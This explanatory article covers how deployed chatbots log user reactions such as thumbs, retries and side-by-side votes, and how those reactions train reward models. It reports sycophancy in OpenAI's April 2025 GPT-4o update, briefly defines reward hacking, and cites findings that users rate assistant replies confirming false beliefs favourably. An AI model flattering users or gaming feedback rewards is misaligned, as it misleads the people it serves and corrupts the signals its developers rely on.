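# User feedback signals from deployed chatbots: what they measure and how they become training rewards

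## What a chat product can record about its users' reactions

A user feedback signal is any logged reaction to a chatbot's output that a company can tie to a particular answer, conversation or user. Signals include deliberate ratings, such as a thumbs-up, and ordinary behaviour, such as copying a paragraph, asking for another attempt or never opening the product again. Companies use these records to compare versions of a model and, in some cases, to train the next one.

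Training on user feedback grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for shaping a language model into an assistant. In its usual form, paid annotators judge model answers under written guidelines, a separate model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the assistant to write answers that the predictor scores highly. Annotators are expensive, and they may not want what users want. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) give this possible mismatch as their reason for turning to users themselves. Users react for free, in huge numbers, to answers to their own questions, but their reactions are hard to interpret.

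### One exchange, from prompt to the next day

A chat product usually shows one answer to each request, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below it, or in some products a heart. Occasionally it shows two answers, asks the user which is better, and records the choice. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work estimating that only 1 to 3 percent of users rate answers, and other work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make users less satisfied.

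A chat product can record several reactions from a user who has asked it to write a letter. If the letter is too stiff, she can press a button that makes the model answer the same prompt again (a retry, or regeneration). She can copy all or part of the letter. If the product has a built-in editor, she can rewrite the opening there, and the log will show which of the model's words she kept. She can also send another message (a continuation), which may be a complaint, such as "too formal, and you forgot the date", or a new request, such as "thanks, now one for the letting agency". The product can also record when she closes the window and whether she comes back the next day.

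| Signal | Kind | What it attaches to | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | explicit | a pair of responses | within a minute or so |
| Thumbs rating or heart | explicit | one response | seconds to minutes |
| Retry | implicit | one response, then a second to the same prompt | seconds to minutes |
| Copy | implicit | a response or a passage in it | seconds to minutes |
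| Edit | implicit | a passage | minutes to days |
| Follow-up message | implicit | the response before it, sometimes the whole conversation | seconds to hours |
| Leaving | implicit | a conversation | only after a silence of some chosen length |
| Return | implicit | a user | a day to several weeks |

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, while implicit feedback is behaviour from which someone else infers a judgement. The distinction is older than chatbots. In *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, a 2003 survey of work on search and recommendation, Kelly and Teevan explain that implicit measures are appealing because a system can collect them without extra work from users, whereas explicit ratings require work whose benefit users may not see. They also warn that observed behaviour may not reflect the intention behind it. For example, a page can stay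 on the screen after its reader has walked away.

Papers on chatbots differ on which reactions count as explicit feedback and which as implicit. Han and colleagues call the heart reaction "implicit" feedback, although a user has to press and hold a message and select the heart. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts ratings and pairwise comparisons as explicit but lists "liking" as implicit, along with copying and sharing. Under the definition above, a heart, a like and a thumb are all explicit, because the user means each as a judgment.

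The column on what a signal attaches to also has a precedent in Oard and Kim's 2001 paper, *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*, which sorted behaviours by the smallest thing a person could be acting on: part of a document, a whole document or a collection. In Kelly and Teevan's extended version, copy-and-paste applies to parts, rating to whole documents and subscribing to collections. For a chatbot, what a signal attaches to determines what it can train. A thumbs-down attaches to one response, so a developer can label that response. A user's return the next day follows everything she read the day before, perhaps on several topics, so it can't be attributed to any single response. Longer delays make attribution harder because more events occur between the answer and the outcome. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals such as retention, the share of users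 active again after a stated number of days, can be much harder to model than reactions to a message.

### Why a chat answer yields less than a page of search results

Search engines improved for two decades using implicit feedback, mostly clicks. Chat logs are harder to use this way because a chatbot usually gives one reply, so users don't show a preference by choosing among several options, as they do when they click on a search result.

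Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions, and had other people judge how relevant each result looked. Clicks were misleading as absolute judgments of a page's relevance, partly because users trusted Google's order. When the judges preferred the top link and a user clicked just one of the first two, that click went to the top link in 19 cases out of 20. When the judges preferred the second link, only 2 of 7 such clicks went to it. The counts are small, but users still favored the top link when the experimenters secretly swapped the two. Users also clicked on less relevant links when the whole list was worse.

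Clicks were much more accurate when treated as choices between links. If a user clicks links 1, 3 and 5 in a list of seven, she probably saw link 2 and skipped it before clicking 3, because people mostly read from the top down. This suggests that she preferred 3 to 2 and, by the same reasoning, 5 to both 2 and 4. We can't infer anything about link 1, which had no skipped link above it, or about links 6 and 7, which she may never have read. These comparisons agreed with the judges 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 89.5 percent agreement between two judges. Shuffling the ranking did not significantly change the accuracy.

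A chatbot normally gives one answer, so users can't skip one result for another as they do on a search page. The log therefore holds no comparison unless the product shows two answers or the user asks for a retry. A reaction to an answer is also coarse. *NExT-Search* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a perspective paper on AI search, points out that a dislike on a written answer does not reveal whether the system split up the question badly, retrieved the wrong pages or summarised good pages wrongly. In ordinary search, the engine can respond to poor feedback on a document by lowering that document in its ranking.

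People seldom click the links in AI answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the browsing records of 900 US adults. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, those users clicked a standard result in 15 percent of searches without an AI summary and 8 percent of searches with one. Clicks on the sources inside the summary came to about 1 percent.

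In a chat product, language mostly replaces clicks as the record of how users react. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) describes the user's next message as, at best, a much weaker signal of satisfaction than clicks. *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* (2024) is more hopeful about requests such as "show me something different", which have no close equivalent on a results page. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, mine follow-up messages because asking users directly can disrupt them. Leaving is harder to interpret than any of these messages, since the user who got a perfect letter and the user who gave up both close the window. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) treats abandonment as a central difficulty.

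### From reactions to a reward model

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to favour. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, describes the usual way to build one. A developer takes an existing language model and adds a small final layer, so that it outputs a single score instead of predicting the next word. The developer then trains it on many past responses, together with what people thought of them, until its scores fit those opinions.

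Once the reward model fits its training data, it scores responses in place of people. The assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In one simple version, the assistant writes several responses to each prompt and is trained on the one with the highest score. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original assistant, because without some limit the assistant can find responses that score well for bad reasons, a failure known as reward hacking.

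A chat product can record users' judgments in two basic forms. A reward label is a number or category assigned to a single response, most simply 1 for good and 0 for bad. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Each form has its own loss, a formula that measures the reward model's error, which training tries to minimize.

**Binary cross-entropy** handles the single label. The reward model gives a probability p that the label y is 1, and the loss is

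loss = −[ y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p) ]

Suppose the landlord letter got a thumbs-up, so y = 1. If the model predicted a 0.8 chance of a thumbs-up, the loss is −ln 0.8, about 0.22. If it predicted 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.30. If the user had instead pressed thumbs-down, so y = 0, the loss for the 0.8 prediction would be −ln 0.2, about 1.61. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average of these losses, and confident mistakes have the largest effect on the adjustment.

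The arithmetic is easy, but it needs reliable 0s. Users can supply them with a thumbs-down, but copying has no equivalent. Wang and colleagues write the observed copy as Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user liked the response and T is 1 if she is in a position or mood to act on it. A copy requires both, so a missing copy could mean that she disliked the response, or that she read it, was content and moved on. Suppose users like 60 of every 100 responses and copy one in ten of those they like. The log would contain 6 copies and 94 blanks, and 54 of the blanks would be responses that users liked. A developer who labels every blank 0 would mislabel more than half of them.

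**The Bradley–Terry loss** handles the pair. It takes its name from a statistical model of 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. The reward model gives the chosen response a score r_c and the rejected one a score r_r, and these scores imply a probability that a person prefers the chosen response:

P = e^r_c / (e^r_c + e^r_r) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r))

loss = −ln P

Suppose the user saw two letters and picked the friendlier one, which the model had scored 1.2 against 0.2 for the other. The difference is 1.0, so P is about 0.73 and the loss about 0.31. If the scores had been reversed, P would be about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31, and training would raise the friendlier letter's score and lower the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss. A Bradley–Terry score therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 1.2 on its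 own does not mean that a letter is good.

Lambert's *Preference Data* stresses that a chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown. If a user compares two letters, for example, both may have the wrong date. Most developers nonetheless train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. Even when annotators mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, training normally keeps only which response won. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists what ends up in the single reward score: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, taste, and the interface through which the person chose.

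A product can use both kinds of data in one training run. Han and colleagues trained one model to predict hearts with a cross-entropy loss and another to predict annotators' preferences with a Bradley–Terry loss, then trained against both. Methods for correcting rare signals and for merging several signals into one label build on these two losses.

### Testing a model on live users

Signals that can't be used to label a single response can still be used to evaluate a whole model. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares how the groups behave. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the version. For example, the share of users who return the next week can be a good measure of a new model when each group has a million users, even though one user's return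 is useless for judging a single response.

The term "A/B test" causes some confusion because it is also used for side-by-side comparisons. Lambert's lecture slides, for example, list ChatGPT's side-by-side question under "A/B testing in production", since one person sees answers A and B and compares them. In an A/B test in the sense used here, each person sees only one version, usually without knowing that another exists, and the company compares the versions statistically.

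### What to ask of a signal

Developers have to decide what a reaction measures before they use it as training data. Copying suggests that a user found the text worth using elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the text is true. A heart may be a response to warmth. The likely meaning of a reaction also depends on the task. In Wang and colleagues' example, users copy good answers to factual questions but seldom copy anything from an open-ended chat, even if they enjoy it.

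A feedback signal's base rate is the share of responses on which it occurs. If one response in a hundred gets a thumbs-up and a developer labels the rest 0, a reward model that predicts 0.01 for every response has an average cross-entropy loss of about 0.06, compared with 0.69 for one that always predicts 0.5. Its loss is low even though it has learned nothing about which responses are good. Selection bias is a separate problem, which arises when the users and moments that yield a signal differ from those that don't. More data doesn't fix it, because if the people who press thumbs-down are mostly angry programmers, a million more presses will also come mostly from angry programmers.

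The developer also decides how to label each reaction, and different choices produce different reward models. One thumbs-down on the landlord letter can become a 0. If the user retried and kept the second letter, it can instead mark the first letter as the rejected response in a preference pair. Or the developer can discard it as an accidental click.

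## Thumbs ratings in Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT both let users give explicit feedback on a reply by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The simplest way to combine the clicks is the positivity rate, the number of thumbs-up divided by the total number of thumbs. If users click thumbs-up 80 times and thumbs-down 20 times, the positivity rate is 80 percent, regardless of how many replies they left unrated.

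Users rate only a small fraction of replies. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, an OpenAI study of consumer use, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one in every 10,000 ChatGPT conversations between June 2024 and June 2025 and found about 60,000 replies that a user had rated and then followed with another message. Consumers sent 451 million messages a day at the start of that period and 2.6 billion at the end, so the sample should hold roughly 45 million messages, or one such rating for every 750. This rough estimate assumes steady growth and that the researchers kept every message in the sampled conversations. The true rate is higher because the count omits ratings at the end of a conversation, but users probably rate fewer than one reply in a hundred.

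### What a click hands over

ChatGPT users can opt out of having OpenAI train on their new conversations, but giving a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down creates an exception. OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation containing that reply, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as the policy stood in August 2026, and its *Data Controls FAQ*. Suppose the user with the landlord letter had opted out, pasted in her lease, discussed her rent arrears for ten messages and then given the last draft a thumbs-up. OpenAI could now train on the lease and the discussion of her arrears as well as the draft.

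The thumbs buttons stay on the screen after a user opts out of training, according to one subscriber's reply to o.auth's OpenAI forum thread, *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?* ChatGPT's feedback form carries a notice that OpenAI may use the current chat for training.

By default, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data, but an organisation can opt in, for example by giving feedback in the Playground, a page where developers try out models. Once an organisation enables this sharing, its members see a thumbs-down button there. Clicking it lets them send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including any uploaded files.

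*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited period and rated ones for longer. A researcher studying how Claude's users behaved a year ago therefore has to rely on the minority who rated a conversation.

Policies like these also affect whose conversations a company can learn from. If users have opted out of training, OpenAI trains only on the conversations they rate, so those who know this and care about their privacy have a reason not to rate any.

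### How a worse model can get better ratings

This example uses invented numbers to show how selection bias can affect a positivity rate. Models A and B each write 100,000 replies. Model A satisfies 90 percent of its users, and model B satisfies 80 percent. Dissatisfied users of either model click a rating 5 percent of the time. Satisfied users click 0.5 percent of the time with A and 2 percent of the time with B, because B has a warmer tone.

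| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 90,000 | 80,000 |
| Share of them who click thumbs-up | 0.5% | 2% |
| Thumbs-up | 450 | 1,600 |
| Dissatisfied users | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of them who click thumbs-down | 5% | 5% |
| Thumbs-down | 500 | 1,000 |
| Positivity rate | 47% | 62% |

Model B scores 15 points higher than Model A even though it disappoints twice as many people. It would have scored 29 percent if its satisfied users had clicked as rarely as A's.

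The arithmetic is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of good outcomes for each bad one:

odds of a thumbs-up = odds of satisfaction × (click rate of the satisfied ÷ click rate of the dissatisfied)

For A this gives 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, or 47 percent positive. For B it gives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, or 62 percent. A company sees only the result, so when positivity rises, it can't tell from the thumbs alone whether more users are satisfied or satisfied users have become more likely to click.

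Counting only the thumbs-down would rank these two models correctly, with 500 for A and 1,000 for B, because dissatisfied users in the example click at the same rate for both. If B's warmth also made its dissatisfied users more forgiving, so that only 2 percent of them clicked, B would get 400 thumbs-down and rank above A on that measure too.

In Sharma and colleagues' sample, the share of Claude ratings that were positive rose from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent in October 2025, or from about three thumbs-up per thumbs-down to about five. This rise is hard to interpret. Claude may have pleased more people, since Anthropic released several better models during that period, but the people who rate may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, fewer users report basic failures, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the ratings.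 Software development, the largest category, did shrink as a share of rated conversations.

### What Claude users rated above average

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto studied how often an assistant risks weakening users' control over their own beliefs and choices. They call this risk disempowerment potential and divide it into three kinds. Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant confirms a doubtful belief, for instance by assuring a user that ordinary coincidences prove she is under surveillance. Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user leaves a moral judgement to the assistant, such as whether her partner is a bad person. Action distortion potential arises when a user leaves a personal decision to the assistant, for example by asking for the exact words of every message to someone he is dating. The researchers use the word "potential"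 because they can seldom tell from a transcript what the user's own values are.

The researchers first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to remove conversations where distortion was barely relevant, such as purely technical work, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then used written criteria to grade each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. If a grade was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had taken effect, such as an expression of regret or an action based on a false belief. The researchers call cases with such signs actualised.

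More than 95 percent of Opus's grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader that always chose "mild" would be within one level whenever a person chose "none", "mild" or "moderate". The grades are better suited to comparing large groups of conversations than to judging individual ones.

The most common kind of severe distortion, reality distortion potential, appeared in only 0.076 percent of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. To analyze ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 43,000 from each full month. They graded the turns leading up to the rated message. For each kind of distortion, they then compared the positivity rate of conversations graded moderate or severe with the baseline of 79.8 percent for all rated conversations.

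Positivity was above the baseline for all three kinds of distortion potential. The patterns were consistent across subject areas, so the result is not simply an effect of people rating chats about relationships more positively than chats about code.

Among the actualised cases, ratings were again above the baseline when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below it when a user seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgement or against their own values. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to regret. People who regretted sending a message drafted by Claude sometimes told it so, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". Most users who had taken up a conspiracy theory said they still believed it, and so had no reason to complain.

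Part of the split comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognised a distorted judgement or action by the user's regret, and a user who expresses regret to the assistant is already likely to press thumbs-down. The result is still informative about thumbs as a training signal, because users can only mark down harms they have noticed. Training on these ratings would penalise bad advice that had visibly backfired and reward responses that pleased users by confirming their false beliefs.

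It is less clear how much the above-baseline ratings reflect users' preferences. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply at the same point in the conversation. The classifiers graded a whole stretch of conversation, so a user may have liked the last reply for reasons unrelated to a distortion thirty messages earlier. Selection bias could also produce the pattern. People who confide in Claude late at night may be more likely to give a thumbs up when satisfied than programmers with a working script, just as model B's satisfied users clicked more often. Sharma and colleagues conclude only that users sometimes favour such conversations in the short term. The data support this conclusion, and would be surprising if users found the behaviour obvious and unpleasant.

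A second analysis is weaker. For each subject area, the researchers compared its monthly share of all rated conversations with the monthly rate of disempowerment potential within it. Over about 14 months, the two rose together for mental health and psychology, with a correlation of 0.92, and moved in opposite directions for software development, at −0.92. This is consistent with users being drawn to conversations with disempowerment potential, but any two trends that move in the same direction for a year will correlate strongly, whatever their causes. The researchers add that the pattern could arise even if users disliked the behaviour in every area, provided they disliked it less in some than in others.

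The researchers also tested whether a reward model would pass users' apparent preference for disempowering answers on to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited such an answer, and the researchers chose among the replies with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets changed the share of disempowering answers little. In this test the reward model did not show the strong preference for them that raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not steer away from them either. The prompts were deliberately unrepresentative, and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent.

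### ChatGPT thumbs against the user's next message

For unrated replies, a company has to infer satisfaction from something else. Chatterji and colleagues built a classifier that uses the user's next message to label the exchange Good, Bad or Unknown. By this measure, good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Meta's researchers instead checked their users' reactions against retention.

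The classifier agreed poorly with human annotators. Three annotators labelled 149 messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and Chatterji and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.14 between the classifier and the annotators' majority view. It was only 0.20 among the annotators themselves, compared with 0.66 on whether a message was related to work. The annotators saw what the user wrote but not the assistant's reply, which must have made satisfaction harder to judge. Even so, a user's next message often doesn't show whether they were satisfied.

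The 60,000 rated replies, 86 percent of them thumbs-up, provided another way to check the classifier. After a thumbs-up, it labelled the next message Good about 9.5 times as often as Bad. After a thumbs-down, it used the two labels about equally often, so when it chose Good or Bad, it agreed with the user only about half the time. An overall accuracy figure would hide this, because a classifier that always answered Good would match 86 percent of the ratings.

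The Unknown label, which covers neutral next messages, was divided about evenly between thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If this means equal counts, a neutral next message was about six times as likely after a thumbs-down as after a thumbs-up, because only 14 percent of the ratings were thumbs-down. Many unhappy users apparently give a thumbs-down without writing a complaint, so counting complaints in the text would miss them.

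Thumbs ratings and the classifier's labels agreed better on groups of messages than on single messages. Requests for information or advice scored higher than requests to produce something on both measures. Random errors in single labels tend to cancel out in large groups, but any bias that affects both measures remains. The mix of topics can also change the average. The classifier labeled more than seven exchanges good for every bad one in small talk and other self-expression, compared with 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. If people chatted more and programmed less, ChatGPT's satisfaction score would go up even if its answers didn't improve.

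Neither measure can replace the other. A user's own rating is better evidence about a single reply, but users rate only a tiny share of replies and choose which ones to rate. The classifier covers every conversation that continues, but it is wrong about many of them.

### Thumbs as a reward at OpenAI

OpenAI has trained ChatGPT on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) lists among the user signals the company uses to teach its models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each reply's training score combines several reward signals, which cover such things as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The developers set the weight of each signal.

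In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using an added training reward based on users' thumbs ratings. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal.

OpenAI's post does not explain how it converted thumbs ratings into numerical rewards. The simplest method would be to label each thumbs-up 1 and each thumbs-down 0, leave out unrated replies, and train a reward model with the cross-entropy loss. In the invented example, that reward model would learn to score B's replies at about 0.62 on average and A's at about 0.47, and training would then push the assistant towards B's tone. Treating every unrated reply as a 0 would be worse, because B gets 1.6 thumbs-up per hundred replies and A gets 0.45, so B would score more than three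 times as high as A despite satisfying fewer people.

OpenAI considers thumbs data often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Both can be true if users mostly give a thumbs-down to report failures but give a thumbs-up for an answer's tone as well as its content. A developer who believed this could give the two buttons different weights, though the Claude ratings suggest that a missing thumbs-down doesn't mean a conversation went well.

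OpenAI also uses thumbs to decide whether to release a finished model. Before a launch, it runs a small A/B test and compares the versions on thumbs, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If the reward already includes thumbs, this test is not an independent check on the reward, because a model that has learned to attract thumbs-up clicks will do well on both. In the 2025 post, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch if testers' impressions or indirect measurements raise concerns, even when the A/B results look good.

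## Side-by-side choices in chat products and public arenas

Users who click thumbs up or down rate a single answer by their own standard. Some products instead show two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The user with the landlord letter might see a stiff draft beside a friendly one, and her choice would give the developer a preference pair, the kind of data the Bradley–Terry loss needs.

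### Where users compare answers

In ChatGPT, the comparison interrupts an ordinary conversation. One user quoted the notice in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*: "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT. Which response do you prefer?" OpenAI's account of its pre-launch tests does not explain how it selects the users or the messages. Google runs similar comparisons in AI Studio, its site for developers to try out models. According to Google's *Feedback* policy page, users "might occasionally" see two responses, and voting is voluntary. With each vote, Google records the conversation, both responses, the choice and technical details such as the model's settings.

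ChatGPT has also asked users to compare answers after a retry. In the May 2023 interface, documented in Cooper and Zafiroglu's *Constraining Participation* (2024), users who regenerated a response could mark the second one as better, worse or the same. People often retry because the first answer disappointed them, so the second will tend to be rated better even when the same model wrote both. The question also appeared when the first answer had failed to load. In *Extend*, a forum user complained of having to compare a response with an error message, and Ibrahim's *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy* asked for a button to report such cases. A developer's post, *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, pointed out that "better" could then mean faster. More recently, according to a reply in the thread *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, "Try again"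 has replaced the earlier answer on the screen, so users have to remember the first answer to compare the two.

Public arenas are websites where people compare models. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and the site then reveals the models' names. Arena reports more than five million votes in total. The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, where visitors can pick a winner or rate the answers as equal, and can add reasons such as "complete" or "superficial".

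| Form | When it appears | What the user can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in ChatGPT | occasionally, in the middle of a chat | first or second response |
| Rating after a retry (ChatGPT, 2023) | after the user regenerates an answer | better, worse or the same |
| Chatbot Arena | in every conversation | A, B, tie, both are bad |
| compar:IA | in every conversation | one of the two, or equal, with optional reasons |

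Companies and arenas know little about who votes. Anyone can use Arena, and the vote data analysed in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) do not identify voters, so one person may have cast many of the votes. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that compar:IA requires no account and is widely used in schools and universities. Its visitors cast a final vote in 36 percent of conversations. That rate is far higher than the rate of thumbs ratings in ChatGPT, but compar:IA's visitors came to compare models.

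### Why a choice is cleaner than a thumb

Thumbs ratings depend on who clicks, which is how model B outscored the better model A in the invented example. A side-by-side choice avoids this because one person judges both answers, so every vote compares the two. Both models also answer the same question, so neither benefits from getting easier ones, and the user's mood and standards apply to both.

Voters' standards change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between models whose versions had stayed fixed. "Both are bad" made up 17.1 percent of votes on average, and its share for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5 percent in 2023 to 23.3 percent in 2024. In 2024,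 when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

The researchers attribute the rise in votes rejecting both answers to higher expectations, set by better models elsewhere. A voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below the quality she now expects, but she can choose the better of two answers whatever her expectations are. The researchers found the same rise among individual voters, whom they followed through an identifier based on the network address. The main rival explanation is that prompts got harder. The rise survived controls for difficulty and topic, but the log contained no prompt text, so the controls relied on labels that a language model had assigned. If the researchers are right, a thumbs-down from 2023 and one from 2024 also reflect different standards, and a developer who pools them will mislabel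 some answers.

### Ties, skips and forced choices

A tie may reflect the question more than the models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate the difficulty and subjectivity of the prompts in 3,000 LMArena votes. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If a visitor asks for the capital of France, two very unequal models will both get it right. On compar:IA, among visitors who voted after asking a question that others had already asked word for word, about four in ten declared the answers equal. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day arena held online and at a conference on language models, ties made up 12 percent of the votes that the organisers kept.

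The "Both are bad" button lets users tell the developer that neither answer was good enough. Without it, a choice between two wrong answers looks the same in the log as a choice between two good ones. The ChatGPT user who posted *Stupid Feature* complained of having to choose between two wrong answers, and another time between two that differed mainly in a capital letter.

Some users get past the question without judging the answers. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, one user reports deleting the chat whenever the notice appears, which leaves no vote. In *I like the way you had it before*, another describes clicking the first option to dismiss the boxes. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common such clicks are. The effect of the clicks depends on the layout. If one user in five always clicks the left-hand answer and the rest have no preference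 overall, a new version that always appears on the left will win 60 percent of the votes. If the product shuffles the sides, these clicks only add noise, and a version that 70 percent of the other users prefer would win 66 percent.

To remove careless votes, *RSI Arena* counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. It also excluded browsers that mostly failed this check and removed other noisy votes, which left 1,291 of 1,685. Almost a quarter of the votes were discarded even though the event was for language-model researchers, which suggests that a company should expect many hasty choices from people it interrupts.

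### Length, formatting, tone and position

Even careful voters may prefer an answer for the way it looks. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on compar:IA, covering 116 chatbots. They began with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score, then added the differences between the two answers in bold text, headers, lists, length, vocabulary and other features. This separates the link between a feature and the vote from the tendency of some chatbots to use that feature more than others.

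Bold text was more strongly linked to winning than any other formatting feature. After controlling for other formatting, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 19 percent higher odds of winning. Controlling for length and language as well reduced this to 11 percent, because longer answers also tend to contain more bold text. Odds 11 percent higher would raise an even chance of winning to about 53 percent. Length itself was associated with 8.3 percent higher odds, and varied vocabulary with 16.8 percent.

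Length mattered much more among short answers. For votes on answers below the median length, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6 percent higher odds, against 6.3 percent for longer answers. Voters may reward an answer for being complete and then stop caring about further text. The longer answer won only 51.05 percent of the time in *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social skills through role play in which annotators followed detailed criteria and justified every choice. However, the median gap in length was three tokens, so a preference for length would have had little effect.

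The effect of formatting also shrank as conversations went on. In the calculation with all features, bold text was associated with 15.8 percent higher odds of being chosen after one question and 3.1 percent after several. Users may look past formatting once they have read more, but those who continue a conversation may also differ from those who stop.

Adjusting the score for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. Models that format heavily mostly fell, and more concise ones rose. It is hard to say whether the new ranking is fairer, because a good answer to a complicated question may need headers and a list, and the adjustment would then remove real quality along with decoration. Only an experiment that varies the presentation of the same content could separate the two, and Zilinskas and colleagues did not run one.

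Tone is harder to measure than bold text. The best evidence about tone from a product is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. Before the launch, OpenAI's A/B tests, whose measures include side-by-side preferences, seemed to show that users liked the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the positive user signals. It did not publish separate results for the side-by-side choices, which may have been less favourable than the other measures. Still, comparing responses directly does not prevent users from choosing flattery if they like it.

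Position has a small effect when the site handles it well. On compar:IA, the left-hand model won 49.94 percent of votes, indistinguishable from half. In *SocialArena*, annotators chose option B 43.63 percent of the time, option A 39.23 percent, and neither the rest of the time. Layout could matter more on a crowded screen. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a ChatGPT user described narrow boxes that cut off the text and required scrolling.

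### How an answer arrives

Chatbots normally stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. The designers of compar:IA expected faster answers to have an advantage in the voting. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Worth the Wait?*, using a cost-saving feature of the platform. From March 2026, compar:IA stored models' answers to opening prompts. When a visitor entered a prompt that a model had already answered, the platform randomly chose whether to replay a stored answer or generate a new one. The developers meant replays to look like streaming, but their code cut the pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer.

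Over about two months, the researchers found 11,699 answers that the platform could have replayed, and 1,005 votes that picked a winner in the conversations containing them. For the same prompt, a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4). A replayed answer beat a new one 22 percent of the time.

The replays might have contained worse text, so the researchers also compared identical answers. For 265 stored texts, they had votes on both the streamed and the replayed version. The same text won 57 percent of the time when it was streamed and 29 percent when it appeared all at once. Voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to call the replayed text incorrect and 23 points less likely to call it complete. Loading speed doesn't change a text's accuracy, so the reasons voters give are poor evidence of what they checked.

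A preference pair made from such a vote contains two texts and no record of how they appeared. A reward model trained on it can attribute the result only to the wording. If a product replayed one model's answers more often than another's, the first model would also seem to write worse.

Some of the penalty came from the contrast with an answer beside it that was still appearing, but replays drew fewer thumbs-up even when both answers were replays. The study can't establish whether people assume that an instant answer took less effort or find a sudden block of text harder to follow. The prompts were also unusual. Ten of them accounted for 62 percent of the eligible answers, and many were short factual questions. However, the penalty was larger for long answers, at 48 points for those over 1,500 characters and 19 points for those under 300.

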